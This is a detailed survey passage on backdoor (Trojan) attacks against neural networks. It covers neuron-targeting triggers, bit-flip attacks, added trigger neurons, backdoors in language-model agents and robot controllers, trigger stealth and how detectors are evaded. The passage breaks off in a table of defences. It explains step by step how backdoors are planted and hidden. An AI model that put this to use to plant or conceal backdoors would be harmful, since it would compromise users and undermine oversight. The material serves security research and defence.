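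Even so, this trigger worked on 99.7% of strangers. Exciting a neuron helped only by nearly doubling the success rate on known people and improving accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Comparing neuron 81 with a single random neuron, neuron 11, can't show how good the selection rule is. Neuron 11 may have been an unusually poor choice, and many other neurons might have worked as well as neuron 81. The size of the gap is also slightly uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports 86.8% success on known people for a one-neuron backdoor with the same 71.7% accuracy.

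The output neuron performed even worse on triggered photographs. Liu and colleagues offer two reasons. The pixels under the mask may influence the target label too weakly for any pattern to produce it, and the attacker has no layers after the output to retrain.

The figures support the second reason better than the first. When the rest of the picture was black, the trigger brought the output neuron to 0.987, so its pixels could produce the label on their own. The trigger failed when the picture also contained a face, which is the problem retraining is meant to solve. The accuracy of 78.0% also matches the clean model's, as one would expect if nobody had changed the weights.

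The test therefore shows that retraining is valuable, but it gives much less evidence about whether an internal neuron is a better target than an output neuron. An attacker could also compute a trigger from the output and then retrain the network. Salem and colleagues' BaN optimises its triggers on the classifier's output while training the classifier, and it succeeds on every image, though its attacker has the training data.

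### Which layer, and how many neurons

The choice of layer involves a trade-off. A neuron in an early convolutional layer receives only a small region of the picture, so most of the trigger's pixels can't affect it. The whole trigger can affect a neuron close to the output, but few layers are then left to retrain. Liu and colleagues tested five layers of the face model, and also an arbitrary logo with no chosen neuron. The best results came from the middle of the range of layers. Retraining took longer for layers closer to the input.

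"Middle" is a loose description, however. According to the files that Liu and colleagues published with their code, they used a layer called FC6 for their main face and age models. The network ends with three fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the activations of the previous layer. FC6 is the first of these, so choosing it leaves only two layers with weights to retrain.

The attacker can also choose several neurons at once, but this usually makes the attack worse. The table shows success rates on inputs from each model's own dataset. The figures for the age and sentence models come from Liu and colleagues' 2017 technical report.

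| Model | Neurons in the whole model | One neuron | Two neurons | All neurons in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 15,241,852 | 86.8% | 81.3% | 53.4% |
| Speech recognition | 4,995,700 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 1,002,347 | 98.4% | 98.0% | 86.1% |
| Sentence attitude | 19,502 | 76.6% | 71.7% | 61.5% |

Accuracy on ordinary inputs also fell, from 71.7% with one neuron to 62.2% with the whole layer in the face model, and from 53.0% to 45.0% in the age model. Liu and colleagues point out that a whole layer includes neurons that are hard to excite. A pixel that raises one neuron's activation may also lower another's.

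The researchers say speech recognition is an exception because its model is much smaller than the face model and most of its neurons are easy to excite. Size can't be the explanation, because the age and sentence models are smaller still and both did worse when more neurons were targeted.

### Five applications

The researchers applied the attack to five models, all from before 2018, that each performed a different kind of task. For four of the models, they also tested the trigger on inputs from an outside dataset.

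| Model | Trigger | Ordinary inputs (change from the clean model) | Triggered inputs, own dataset | Triggered inputs, outside dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Patch covering 7% of the image | 75.4% correct (−2.6 points) | 95.5% success | 100% success |
| Speech recognition | Noise covering 10% of the recording's spectrogram | 96% correct (−3 points) | 100% success | 100% success |
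| Age recognition | Patch covering 7% of the image | 55.6% correct (−0.2 points) | 100% success | 100% success |
| Sentence attitude | Five words in an input of 64 | 75.5% correct (−3.5 points) | 90.8% success | 88.6% success |
| Driving | Roadside billboard | Steering error of 0.018 (no change) | Steering error of 0.393 | Not tested |

The speech model recognises spoken digits from zero to nine. It receives each recording as a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each pitch is at each moment, so the attacker can compute the trigger the same way as for a photograph. In the researchers' slides, the trigger is a hiss at the start of the recording that makes the model label a spoken "seven" as "zero".

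The age model sorts faces into eight age ranges, and the backdoor made it place a woman over 60 in the range from 0 to 2. On ordinary faces, the model's accuracy at choosing the exact range fell by only 0.2 points. Researchers often also count an answer as correct if it falls in a neighbouring range, and by that measure accuracy fell by 8.5 points to 80.6%. When the backdoored model was wrong, it was more often off by more than one range, which a buyer who checked only exact-range accuracy would have missed.

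The sentence model classifies sentences as positive or negative, and the target label was "positive". The trigger was the five words "trope", "everyday", "mythology", "sparkles" and "ruthless", starting at the 25th word. Liu and colleagues also tested a three-word trigger, which succeeded 76.6% of the time, and the single word "affirming", which succeeded 75.3% of the time.

These results are weaker than they appear. With only two labels, a trigger that did nothing would still score about 50% if half the test sentences were positive. The researchers write that they chose words without an attitude, but "affirming" is hardly neutral and might make even a clean model more likely to call a sentence positive. They don't report how a clean model responds to the triggers. The model they attacked has only one convolutional and one fully connected layer, so they could compute triggers only from the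 last layer, and the advice to use a middle layer doesn't apply.

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model might attract more downloads if it scores higher than the original. Liu and colleagues raised their models' scores by adding the public dataset that users would probably test on to the retraining data. The face model's accuracy rose 1.6 points above the original's, to 79.6%, and the age model's rose 7.9 points, to 63.7%. The models weren't better, because they had trained on the test data. The backdoor's success rate on known faces also fell, to 67.2%.

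They repeated this with two widely shared models that classify photographs of objects. VGG16 gained 2.7 points of accuracy, and its backdoor worked on 99% of images from its own dataset. GoogLeNet gained 0.3 points, and its backdoor worked on 66.4%. The researchers did not upload the models, for security and ethical reasons, so they didn't test whether anyone would download them.

### The billboard

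The driving model steers a car in a simulator. It receives the car's camera image and outputs a number from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). The attacker displays the trigger on a billboard beside the road and retrains the model to turn slightly right whenever the billboard is in view.

A driving model makes a new decision many times a second, and each decision changes what the camera shows next. A slight turn can therefore lead to a serious error if the model keeps repeating it. In the researchers' video, the car follows the road on an ordinary lap, but turns right when it reaches the billboards and leaves the track.

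The researchers measured steering error as the sum of squared differences between the model's output and the correct value. The error stayed at 0.018 without the billboard and rose to 0.393 with it. They don't say how many frames the sum covers, so these figures can't be converted into the size of a typical steering mistake. They also don't report how often the car left the road.

They put the billboard in several places along the road, and its position in the picture must also have changed as the car moved. The model still responded. This is the closest the paper comes to testing a moving trigger, but it doesn't show that a computed pattern tolerates movement on its own, because the retraining data may have included the billboard at many positions and distances.

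### After a user retrains the model

Many people who download a model retrain its last layers for a different task, which removes the target label from the model. Liu and colleagues tested whether any of the backdoor survives this. They took an age model with a backdoor in conv3, its last convolutional layer, and retrained the final two layers to recognise gender. Only one of these layers had weights to retrain, because the other was the softmax, which just turns scores into probabilities. They did the same with a clean age model.

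| Original age model | Accuracy on ordinary faces | Accuracy on faces with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Backdoored | 76.2% | 56.0% |

The trigger barely affected the clean model, so the patch wasn't hiding important parts of the face. It cut the retrained, backdoored model's accuracy by 20 points, to not far above chance for guessing between two genders. On ordinary faces, that model was only half a point less accurate than the clean one, so its accuracy there didn't reveal the backdoor.

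An attacker gains less from this than from the original backdoor, because the trigger now disrupts the answer without determining it. Gu and colleagues had found the same kind of damage when they retrained their road-sign network for Swedish signs, also keeping the layers that responded to the trigger. Liu and colleagues didn't test retraining more of the network, which could change the neurons that carry the backdoor.

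## Later attacks built around selected neurons

Researchers use "targeting neurons" to describe attacks that work quite differently. Liu and colleagues' 2018 attack computes a trigger to excite an existing neuron. Other attacks change the weights attached to chosen neurons, or add new neurons that recognise a trigger. An attack can also combine these methods. Jin and colleagues use "neuron Trojans" only for attacks that modify a few neurons inside the network. Their definition excludes Liu and colleagues' attack, even though its trigger depends on a chosen neuron.

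### Flipping bits in a finished network

Targeted Bit Trojan, the attack in *TBT* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), combines a computed trigger with changes to a few weights. It targets a network already running on someone else's computer. The attacker can't retrain the network, but may be able to change single bits of its weights through Rowhammer, a hardware weakness in which very frequent access to some memory cells flips bits in others. The attacker must know the network's structure and all its weights, but needs no training data, only a sample of test images (128 for CIFAR-10).

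The attack changes only the last layer, which turns the activations of the layer before it into a score for each label. The attacker does the preparation on a copy of the network:

1. Rank the neurons that feed the last layer by the gradients of their weights to the target label, and choose those with the largest.
2. Compute a trigger that pushes the activation of every chosen neuron towards 10.
3. Adjust the chosen neurons' weights in the last layer so that clean images keep their labels and triggered images get the target label.
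4. Compare the old and new weights to find which bits differ.

Step 2 minimises

|g(x̂) − t_a|²

where x̂ is the trigger on an otherwise black image, g(x̂) holds the chosen neurons' activations, and t_a is a list of tens. If two chosen neurons have activations of 4 and 9, the cost is 36 + 1 = 37. This is the same kind of cost that Liu and colleagues used. Step 3 minimises the sum of the losses on clean and triggered images.

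The network stores each weight as an eight-bit whole number, which it multiplies by a fixed step size. The first bit is worth −128 and the others 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 5 is 00000101. Flipping the bit worth 64 turns 5 into 69. Changing 5 to 74, which is 01001010, takes five flips, although 74 is only slightly further from 5 than 69 is.

Rakin and colleagues' loss function doesn't include the number of bit flips, which probably makes the attack less efficient than it could be. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, each changed weight needed between 3.5 and 4.4 flips on average, while replacing a weight with a random eight-bit number would take about four.

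The paper's headline result is that flipping 84 of 88 million bits made the model give 92% of triggered CIFAR-10 images the target label. Those flips also cut accuracy on clean images from 91.9% to 82.3%. The table gives results for ResNet-18 with a trigger covering just under 10% of the image.

| Weights changed | Bits flipped | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37 | 79.5% | 79.7% |
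| 24 | 84 | 82.3% | 91.9% |
| 97 | 413 | 89.1% | 93.2% |
| 188 | 803 | 89.2% | 95.6% |

An attacker who wants to keep clean accuracy close to normal therefore needs about 400 flips. Enlarging the trigger from 6.25% to 11.82% of the image also raised clean accuracy, from 77.2% to 90.6%, with roughly the same number of changed weights. On ImageNet, changing 150 weights gave a success rate of 99.98%.

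The best position for the trigger depended on the target label. For one label, a trigger in the bottom-right corner succeeded 80.8% of the time and one in the top-left corner 96.4%. An attacker therefore benefits from choosing the position carefully before computing the trigger, but these results don't show that a finished trigger would still work if it were moved.

### Two rules for choosing a neuron

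Liu and colleagues' rule adds up the sizes of a neuron's incoming weights, so it picks the same neuron whatever the target label. Rakin and colleagues' rule concerns the neuron's outgoing weight to one particular label. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient of that weight for a single image is

g_j = (p − y) · a_j

where p is the probability the network gives to the target label, y is 1 if the image really has that label and 0 otherwise, and a_j is the neuron's activation. Suppose the target label is "ship" and a picture of a dog gets a probability of 0.2 for it. A neuron with an activation of 3 then has a gradient of 0.6, and one with an activation of 0.5 has a gradient of 0.1. The rule adds up these gradients over the sample images and ignores the sign of the total.

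A neuron can therefore rank highly because it is already active on ordinary images. Changing its weight then has a large effect, but also shifts the scores of those images, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. Like Liu and colleagues' rule, this rule doesn't account for whether pixels under the mask can excite the neuron.

Rakin and colleagues also ran a version of Liu and colleagues' attack on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. It changed 5,120 weights, leaving 88.2% clean accuracy and a 93.7% success rate. Their own attack, Targeted Bit Trojan, changed 150 weights, with 86.3% clean accuracy and a 93.2% success rate. They call their attack stronger, but its only advantage in these figures is that it changed fewer weights. The figures also don't show which selection rule is better, because the attacks retrained different numbers of weights.

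Both attacks did badly on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Clean accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 75%, and about 75% of triggered images received the target label. BadNets scored about 99% or more on both measures, but its attacker had the training data and could change the whole network.

### Adding neurons that recognise a trigger

An attacker who can add neurons can choose any pattern and build a neuron to match it, instead of searching for a pattern that excites existing neurons.

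*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) adds a neuron that responds to one particular picture. The neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and outputs 1 if the result equals the value that the chosen picture produces. Otherwise it outputs 0 and has no effect. When it outputs 1, its outgoing weights change the next layer's input sums to exactly those that a picture from the target class would produce. For example, if the chosen picture gives two neurons in the next layer sums of 1 and 4, and the target picture gives them 5 and 2, the outgoing weights are 4 and −2.

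The researchers acknowledge that only specific inputs can trigger this backdoor. The attacker cannot stamp the trigger on other pictures, so this method is much less flexible than a patch. "One neuron" is a loose description, because in full-sized networks the added unit compares an array of activations instead of a single sum.

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, add a small separate network called TrojanNet. It has 32 neurons in four layers, and its only input is a fixed block of four by four pixels. Each trigger has five black and eleven white pixels, which allows 4,368 patterns, so every label can have its own. The attacker trains TrojanNet in advance to recognise the patterns and to output zeros for everything else, including random pieces of photographs. A final step combines its output with the original network's:

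y = softmax[(0.7 · y_trojan + 0.3 · y_original) / 0.1]

On a clean image, y_trojan is all zeros, so the original network's top label still ranks first. With a trigger, the target label's value inside the brackets is at least 0.7, and every other label's is at most 0.3.

Tang and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy, but accuracy depends only on which label ranks first. Under the published formula, the original ImageNet network's 100% confidence in an answer falls to about 2%, because the softmax also gives some probability to each of the other 999 labels. A user who checked the probabilities might notice this. TrojanNet also depends on the trigger's position, since it receives only one block of pixels. The researchers propose a way to reduce this problem.

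In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) add a neuron just after the first convolutional layer. It takes one binary digit from each of 32 activations and becomes active only when the digits match a secret pattern. The chance of a random match is about 1 in 4.3 billion. When the neuron is active, it alters the first layer's output so that the later layers produce the target label.

The attacker chooses the secret pattern at random, then uses a random search to find tiny pixel changes that produce that pattern in a particular picture. The search is run separately for each picture, but it does not optimise the pixels to excite a trained neuron. Many different sets of changes work for the same picture. The neuron takes its input from activations at fixed positions, so shifting the picture by a few pixels would probably break the match.

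| Attack | What the new neurons recognise | What the attacker needs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoTrojan | One chosen picture | Ability to add neurons; a picture from the target class helps but isn't essential | Worked for five pictures at every layer of two networks; none of 1,000 other pictures set it off |
| TrojanNet | Patterns in one block of pixels | Ability to add neurons and connect them to the input and output; no training data | 100% success on four image datasets, with up to 1,283 target labels |
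| LoneNeuron | A secret pattern in the first layer's activations | Ability to change the model's code; training data optional | 100% success on every image model, including a vision transformer; 74% to 75% of words in speech recognition |

All three attacks change the structure of the network, which the attacker in BadNets cannot do without the buyer noticing. LoneNeuron surveyed 400 people to find out how likely users were to notice such a change. Only 21.8% of practitioners and 44.6% of machine-learning researchers said they would inspect a third-party model's code by hand.

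Tang and colleagues compared BadNets with a version of Liu and colleagues' attack, which computes its trigger, and gave both attacks real training data. On three datasets, the computed trigger succeeded at least 99.5% of the time. The BadNets trigger succeeded between 97.2% and 98.4% of the time and reduced clean accuracy more. Rakin and colleagues found that BadNets did better on CIFAR-10, succeeding 99.8% of the time, but in their test only BadNets could retrain the whole network.

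### What replaces the mask in text

*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* defines a text trigger as an inserted character, word or phrase. The attacker chooses both the text and where to insert it. Unlike a patch, which covers part of an image, the inserted text leaves the original words intact and moves those after it to later positions.

Computing a text trigger is harder than computing a patch. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one, called its embedding. Gradient descent can move a pixel from 0.50 to 0.51, but there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". *Patronus* (2025), which describes a defence that searches for hidden triggers, deals with this by using a linear approximation. In its usual form, the estimated effect of replacing one token with another is

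change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · G

where e_old and e_new are the two embeddings and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding. Let e_old be (1, 0) and G be (2, −1). A token with the embedding (0, 1) has an estimated effect of −3, and one with (−1, 0.5) has an estimated effect of −4.5, so the search prefers the latter. The estimate can be wrong because replacing a token is a large step. Searching for several tokens at once can also produce combinations that aren't valid words, so Patronus restricts the search to a dictionary.

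*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (2025) describes an attack that optimises the trigger as an embedding, together with the model, then converts it into tokens and inserts them at random positions in the training text. The attack resembles BaN more than it resembles Liu and colleagues' method, because it trains the trigger and the model together and targets no particular neuron. It also works with "experts" rather than individual neurons. Experts are the groups of neurons in a mixture-of-experts model, and each token passes through only a few of them.

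A trigger's position seems to matter much less in language models than in small image classifiers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) tested triggers at the beginning, middle and end of prompts on backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (2024), and the success rate hardly changed. This is plausible because a transformer applies the same neurons to every token, and attention can carry information from a trigger to later parts of the text.

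Other trigger words also activated the backdoors, so the models had evidently learned something broader than the original phrase. But such results need to be compared with results from prompts without a trigger, because backdoor training can also make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests in general.

### Rewriting neurons in language models and robots

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested a neuron-level backdoor on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands. Their method, Lazarus, rewrites dormant neurons, which can be removed with little effect on the model's predictions. It sets each neuron's incoming weights so that the trigger activates it, and its outgoing weights so that it makes one chosen token more likely. Several of these neurons together produce a short text chosen by the attacker.

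The rewritten neurons work much like the neurons that other attacks add, but the model keeps its original size and structure. The trigger can be an ordinary string anywhere in the text the agent receives, so the attacker doesn't have to optimise it. Zeng and colleagues say that an AI coding agent, Claude Code, discovered the central idea on its own.

Changing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nemotron-Terminal-8B made the model produce the chosen text in 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The researchers set the weights using only 23 examples. They describe Qwen3.6-27B as equally vulnerable, but their figures for it are lower. Changing six neurons worked 51.0% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. The text also has to match the format that the agent's software expects. One edited model, tested with an unfamiliar format, produced exactly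 the intended action only 40% of the time.

*FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses bit flips to attack models that control robots based on camera images and written instructions. The attack alters a neuron to respond to an existing object, such as a red mug, whereas the earlier attack by Liu and colleagues fitted a trigger to a neuron. It changes 60 bits in the neuron's incoming weights and bias so that the mug excites it, and 8 bits in one outgoing weight so that its activation disrupts the robot's movements. The model applies the neuron with the same weights to every patch of the image, which should help the mug work from different places. The researchers also used many mug positions when choosing which bits to flip.

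In simulated tests on two models, the attack succeeded 90.22% to 100% of the time, and the robots' success rate on ordinary tasks fell by at most 1.5 percentage points. The trigger was not perfectly specific. In one set of tests, robots completed about 95% or more of their tasks with a green mug in view, but only 65% to 83% with an orange one.

This attack needed fewer flips than Targeted Bit Trojan and did less damage to normal performance, but its goal was easier because it only has to make the robot fail, while Targeted Bit Trojan has to produce a particular label. Earlier researchers severely damaged several language models by flipping a single bit, according to *TFL* (2026), so a small number of flips isn't remarkable in itself. It is harder to limit the damage to inputs that contain the trigger.

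### Single neurons and learned backdoors

Lazarus and FlipVLA show that a few neurons are enough to build a backdoor, but a backdoor that a language model learns in training may be spread across much more of the model. Several studies have examined Gaperon, a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors. A trigger phrase makes these models switch from English to another language.

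*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to find which ones affect the output. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, the representation of the trigger formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. Some of the attention heads involved also process ordinary French and German. An attention head moves information between tokens and is a much larger unit than a neuron.

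*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a nine-token Latin trigger that makes the 8-billion-parameter model continue in French. The researchers trained simple classifiers to identify the language from the model's activations, and these still indicated English in the middle and later layers. The researchers conclude that the trigger's signal travels in a separate subspace, a set of directions in the activations that can each involve many neurons.

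*LLM Forensics* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into features that can each combine many neurons. The study distinguishes features that detect the trigger from features that cause the change of language, so changing a unit that responds to the trigger won't necessarily remove the backdoor. It also concludes that the backdoor uses the model's existing language components. This seems to conflict with the evidence for a separate subspace, but they could both be true if the signal travels in that subspace and reaches the ordinary language components only near the output.

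The Gaperon results may not apply to other backdoors, since they all concern language switching in one family of models. The backdoors may also vary in strength. In early tests for *LLM Forensics*, the released models didn't respond reliably to their triggers, possibly because their training data contained very few examples.

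## How visible the triggers are, and what hiding them costs

Researchers call a backdoor attack "stealthy" in three senses: people don't notice the trigger in an input, the model's accuracy looks normal when a buyer tests it on ordinary inputs, or a detector doesn't flag the attack. An attack can be stealthy in one sense but not another. For example, a less noticeable trigger can make the backdoor easier to expose with an accuracy test.

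The attacker also has to consider which pictures people will see. Saha and colleagues hid the trigger in the training pictures but pasted a visible patch on the pictures they used in the attack. Narisada and colleagues object that defenders can easily detect this patch, and their own method hides the trigger at both stages. The attacker in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* retrains the model in private, so other people can see the trigger only when the attacker uses it.

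### Smaller and fainter triggers on faces

Liu and colleagues tested face triggers of three sizes and four levels of transparency. A transparent trigger lets part of the face show through. Before the attack, the model correctly identified 78.0% of ordinary photographs.

| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Success on known people | Success on strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% of the image | 55.2% | 71.5% | 100% |
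| 7% of the image | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 10% of the image | 78.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0% transparent | 72.0% | 98.8% | 100% |
| 30% transparent | 71.7% | 86.8% | 100% |
| 50% transparent | 72.0% | 59.2% | 98.7% |
| 70% transparent | 71.8% | 36.2% | 91.0% |

The smallest trigger was the hardest to see but the easiest to expose by testing, because it lowered the model's accuracy by 22.8 points, while the largest didn't lower it at all. Liu and colleagues explain that a larger trigger makes triggered pictures easier to tell apart from ordinary ones.

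However, a buyer would notice the damage only with the right test. These accuracies come from the model's original dataset, which the attack assumes is often unavailable. The researchers also used Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard benchmark, to check whether the model produces similar internal values for different photographs of the same person. The model with the 4% trigger scored 90.1% on this test, only 1.5 points below the clean model.

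Making the trigger more transparent hardly changed accuracy on ordinary photographs, but it made the backdoor unreliable on people the model had been trained to recognise. At 70% transparency, the backdoor still worked on 91% of people who were not in the training data, so an attacker from that group could use a much fainter trigger.

The 7% trigger and the fully opaque one have identical results, which suggests that the researchers ran the size test with opaque patches. If so, the only trigger that didn't change accuracy was an opaque patch over a tenth of the picture. They don't report results for a large, faint patch.

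Size had a similar effect in speech recognition. When the trigger noise filled 5% of the recording, accuracy on ordinary recordings was 92.0% and the attack succeeded 82.8% of the time. At 15%, accuracy rose to 97.5% and the attack's success rate to 100%. The clean model's accuracy was 99%. Liu and colleagues write that people can hardly tell the triggered recordings from the originals, but they report no listening test.

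### What "7% * 70%" means

In the paper's main results, the face trigger succeeded on 95.5% of known people. The summary table lists this trigger as "7% * 70%", where the second number is its transparency, according to the text. But in the transparency test, a 70% transparent trigger succeeded on only 36.2%.

The test of trigger shapes offers an explanation:

| Shape | Accuracy on ordinary photographs | Success on known people |
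|---|---|---|
| Square | 71.7% | 86.8% |
| Apple logo | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| Watermark | 74.8% | 59.1% |

The main result is identical to the Apple logo's. The square's result matches that of the 30% transparent trigger on both measures, although the two differ on Labeled Faces in the Wild (89.0% against 91.6%). The researchers therefore probably tested all three shapes at 30% transparency, and the "70%" in the summary table probably means opacity, the share of the trigger's own colour in the blend. The age model supports this reading, because the summary table also lists its trigger as "7% * 70%", while a later section gives an age trigger of the same size a transparency of 30%.

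The trigger that worked 95.5% of the time was probably a fairly solid logo and the most successful of three shapes, although the label, taken literally, describes a very faint trigger.

A watermark might attract the least suspicion, since many photographs have one, but it worked much less well on known people. Liu and colleagues attribute this to pooling layers, which pass on only the largest activation in each small region. If the face produces an activation of 5 in some region, a solid patch that produces 8 there will replace it, but a thin watermark stroke that produces 3 will be dropped and have no effect on later layers. This would also explain why the watermark excited its neuron strongly during the optimisation, when the rest of the picture was black and produced no competing activations.

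### Spreading a faint trigger over the whole picture

Salem and colleagues made their triggers fainter by using a mask value between 0 and 1 for the pixels under the trigger. This value, which they call the scale, is the trigger's opacity, so a scale of 0.3 corresponds to 70% transparency. They tested c-BaN on MNIST at scales from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. At 0.5 and above, the attack succeeded on every triggered image, and the model was 99% accurate on clean ones. Below 0.5, the success rate fell but clean accuracy stayed the same, as it had in the face model. Results on CelebA and CIFAR-10 were similar.

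A trigger as large as the image could be much fainter. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded 100% of the time at a scale of 0.1, and clean accuracy fell only from 92% to 91.7%. Salem and colleagues judged from sample images that these triggers are hardly visible.

An image-sized trigger can change the picture more in total than a small patch, yet still be hard to see because it changes each pixel only slightly. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a five-by-five patch at a scale of 0.5 changes 25 pixels by up to 0.5 each, for a total of up to 12.5. An image-sized trigger at a scale of 0.1 changes 1,024 pixels by up to 0.1 each, for a total of up to 102.4. However, the attacker can't move the image-sized trigger around the picture.

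Liu and colleagues' watermark was also spread across the picture, but it performed badly. This is probably because, unlike Salem and colleagues, they could not train the whole network on real images.

### Faint triggers that still excite a neuron

Li, Xue and colleagues (2019), in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, say that triggers computed by Liu and colleagues' method are even more obvious than those of BadNets. They changed the optimisation so that it also keeps the trigger faint. It starts from random noise α₀ and looks for a trigger α that minimises

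θ · ‖A(α) − c · A(α₀)‖ + λ · ‖α‖

A gives the activations of the chosen neurons, and the researchers set c to 10, so if the noise gives a neuron an activation of 0.5, the target is 5. The second part grows with the size of the trigger, and θ and λ weight the two parts. The parts conflict because the easiest way to raise the activation is to make the pixels stronger. The program therefore excites the neuron first, then shrinks the trigger without losing too much of the activation.

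The researchers tried three measures of the trigger's size: its overall strength, the number of pixels it changes, and the largest change to any pixel. Limiting overall strength still gave success rates above 90% on CIFAR-10, but the network needed more than ten passes through the data to learn these triggers well, compared with a few when the number of pixels was limited.

They also hid text in the images by changing the last binary digits of the pixel values. This version doesn't target neurons. A text of 200 characters was harder to see than one of 600, but the network needed 300 passes to learn the shorter text and only 11 to learn the longer one.

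To measure visibility, Li and colleagues used two scores that estimate how similar two images look to a person. PASS aligns the images and compares their brightness, contrast and structure, and identical images score 1. LPIPS compares the activations that the images produce in a trained network, and identical images score 0. These are the averages for CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | PASS | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
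| BadNets, one pixel | 0.9916 | 0.0079 |
| BadNets, four-pixel pattern | 0.9714 | 0.0238 |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 0.9610 | 0.0414 |
| Neuron-targeting, limited overall strength | 0.9980 | 0.0156 |
| Neuron-targeting, limited number of pixels | 0.9908 | 0.0313 |
| Neuron-targeting, limited largest change | 0.9900 | 0.0295 |
| Hidden text of 500 characters | 0.9997 | 0.00014 |

Liu and colleagues' method has the worst scores, and all three limits improve them. But as measured by LPIPS, a single bright pixel changes the image less than any of the faint neuron-targeting triggers.

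Scores like these can be misleading for small patches because they average over the image. PASS divides the image into blocks and averages their scores. If an image has 64 blocks and a glaring patch reduces one block's score to 0 while the others stay at 1, the average is still 63/64, or about 0.984.

### What people notice

Tests with people are more convincing, and some well-known attacks do poorly on them. A NeurIPS reviewer of Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack objected that the added pattern was "very visible", and repeated the objection after reading their reply. Nguyen and Tran call the patterns unnatural in their conclusion and say they want to make them less perceptible. Computing a separate trigger for every image therefore doesn't make the trigger hard to see.

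Nguyen and Tran tested whether people could spot altered pictures, including those made with WaNet, their image-warping attack. They taught 40 people how the attack worked, then showed them 25 pictures of traffic signs and an altered copy of each, and asked whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The participants mistook 38.6% of the warped pictures for genuine ones, compared with 8.7% of those with a patch and 1.4% of those with a blended trigger.

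In Nguyen and Tran's test, participants caught 61.4% of the warped pictures and wrongly rejected 17.4% of the genuine ones. Guessing would have given 50% for both, so they did clearly better than chance, although Nguyen and Tran conclude that people can't detect the warp. The warp may have been easier to spot than in real use, because each altered picture was in the same set as its original. The test didn't include the triggers of Salem and colleagues or Nguyen and Tran's own earlier patterns, although the paper says that people can easily spot both.

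*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) describes an attack on people who enlarge a small dataset with pictures from an image generator. The attacker changes the generator's internal representation of a picture partway through generation, so the trigger becomes part of the finished image. The researchers briefed 20 people on typical triggers and showed them 200 groups of five pictures from each of three datasets, with one poisoned picture in each group. The participants chose the wrong picture 80.2% of the time, no better than the 80% expected from random guessing.

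The attack barely affected clean accuracy, but its success rate averaged 71.7% over six datasets and was only 39.9% on a dataset of 196 types of car. The researchers also tuned six older attacks to be invisible, and the best of these averaged 25.3%. All the attacks had to keep the correct labels on poisoned pictures, and some of the datasets had only 100 pictures per class, so the low rates aren't due to invisibility alone.

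Results also depend on what participants are asked to do. For *Megatron* (2024), an attack on vision transformers, volunteers saw clean and poisoned pictures side by side and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. More than half of the poisoned pictures scored above 4.9. The pictures looked alike to the volunteers, but asking people to find the altered one is a harder test for the attacker.

*Sneaky Spikes* (2023) compared still and moving triggers in recordings from cameras that register changes in brightness instead of whole frames. On average, 50.6% of the 25 participants found the still triggers and 73.3% found the moving ones, so movement seems to have made triggers easier to notice. Participants failed to find triggers in the busiest part of the image. Another type, which the researchers call dynamic, was found by 4% of participants at the weaker strength setting and by 96% when the setting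 was ten times higher.

### Triggers in plain sight

A trigger can also escape notice because it looks ordinary. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-Specific, and Compatible Triggers* (2023) describes an attack that adds a suitable object, such as a harness, to a picture. The researchers argue that a visible object allows larger changes to the picture, which helps the trigger survive distortions such as JPEG compression.

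The inspection test also differed between attacks. The 40 participants had to separate ten pictures with an added harness from ten that had contained one from the start, while for other attacks they had to separate altered pictures from unaltered ones. The fooling rates therefore aren't directly comparable, because people could see the harness and only had to decide whether it had been added.

Liu and colleagues rely on the same idea when they call their roadside billboard stealthy because billboards are common, though they didn't test whether drivers would find it odd. Using an ordinary object is also risky for the attacker, because if a real harness sets off the backdoor too, the model will make mistakes on ordinary pictures, and a buyer whose test set contains enough harnesses could notice.

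## What detectors assume, and what they find

Salem and colleagues, like Nguyen and Tran, argue roughly that detectors miss dynamic backdoors because they look for one small pattern that gives every image the same label, and a dynamic backdoor has no such pattern. Both teams report that their backdoors got past the leading detectors of 2020.

The first step is true of only some detectors. Between them, the two teams tested seven defences. One of them, Mode Connectivity, tries to repair a model without looking for any particular sign of a backdoor. The other six depend on quite different signs:

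| Defence | Where the trigger must be | What the pattern must do | What the neurons must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | In one small area, the same for every image | Work on every image | Nothing in particular |
| ABS | Anywhere | Work on every image | Include one that can push the output to the target label |
| STRIP | Anywhere | Keep working when the picture around it changes | Nothing in particular |
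| Februus | In one region that dominates the model's decision | Nothing in particular | Nothing in particular |
| Fine-Pruning | Anywhere | Nothing in particular | Include some that matter only to the backdoor |
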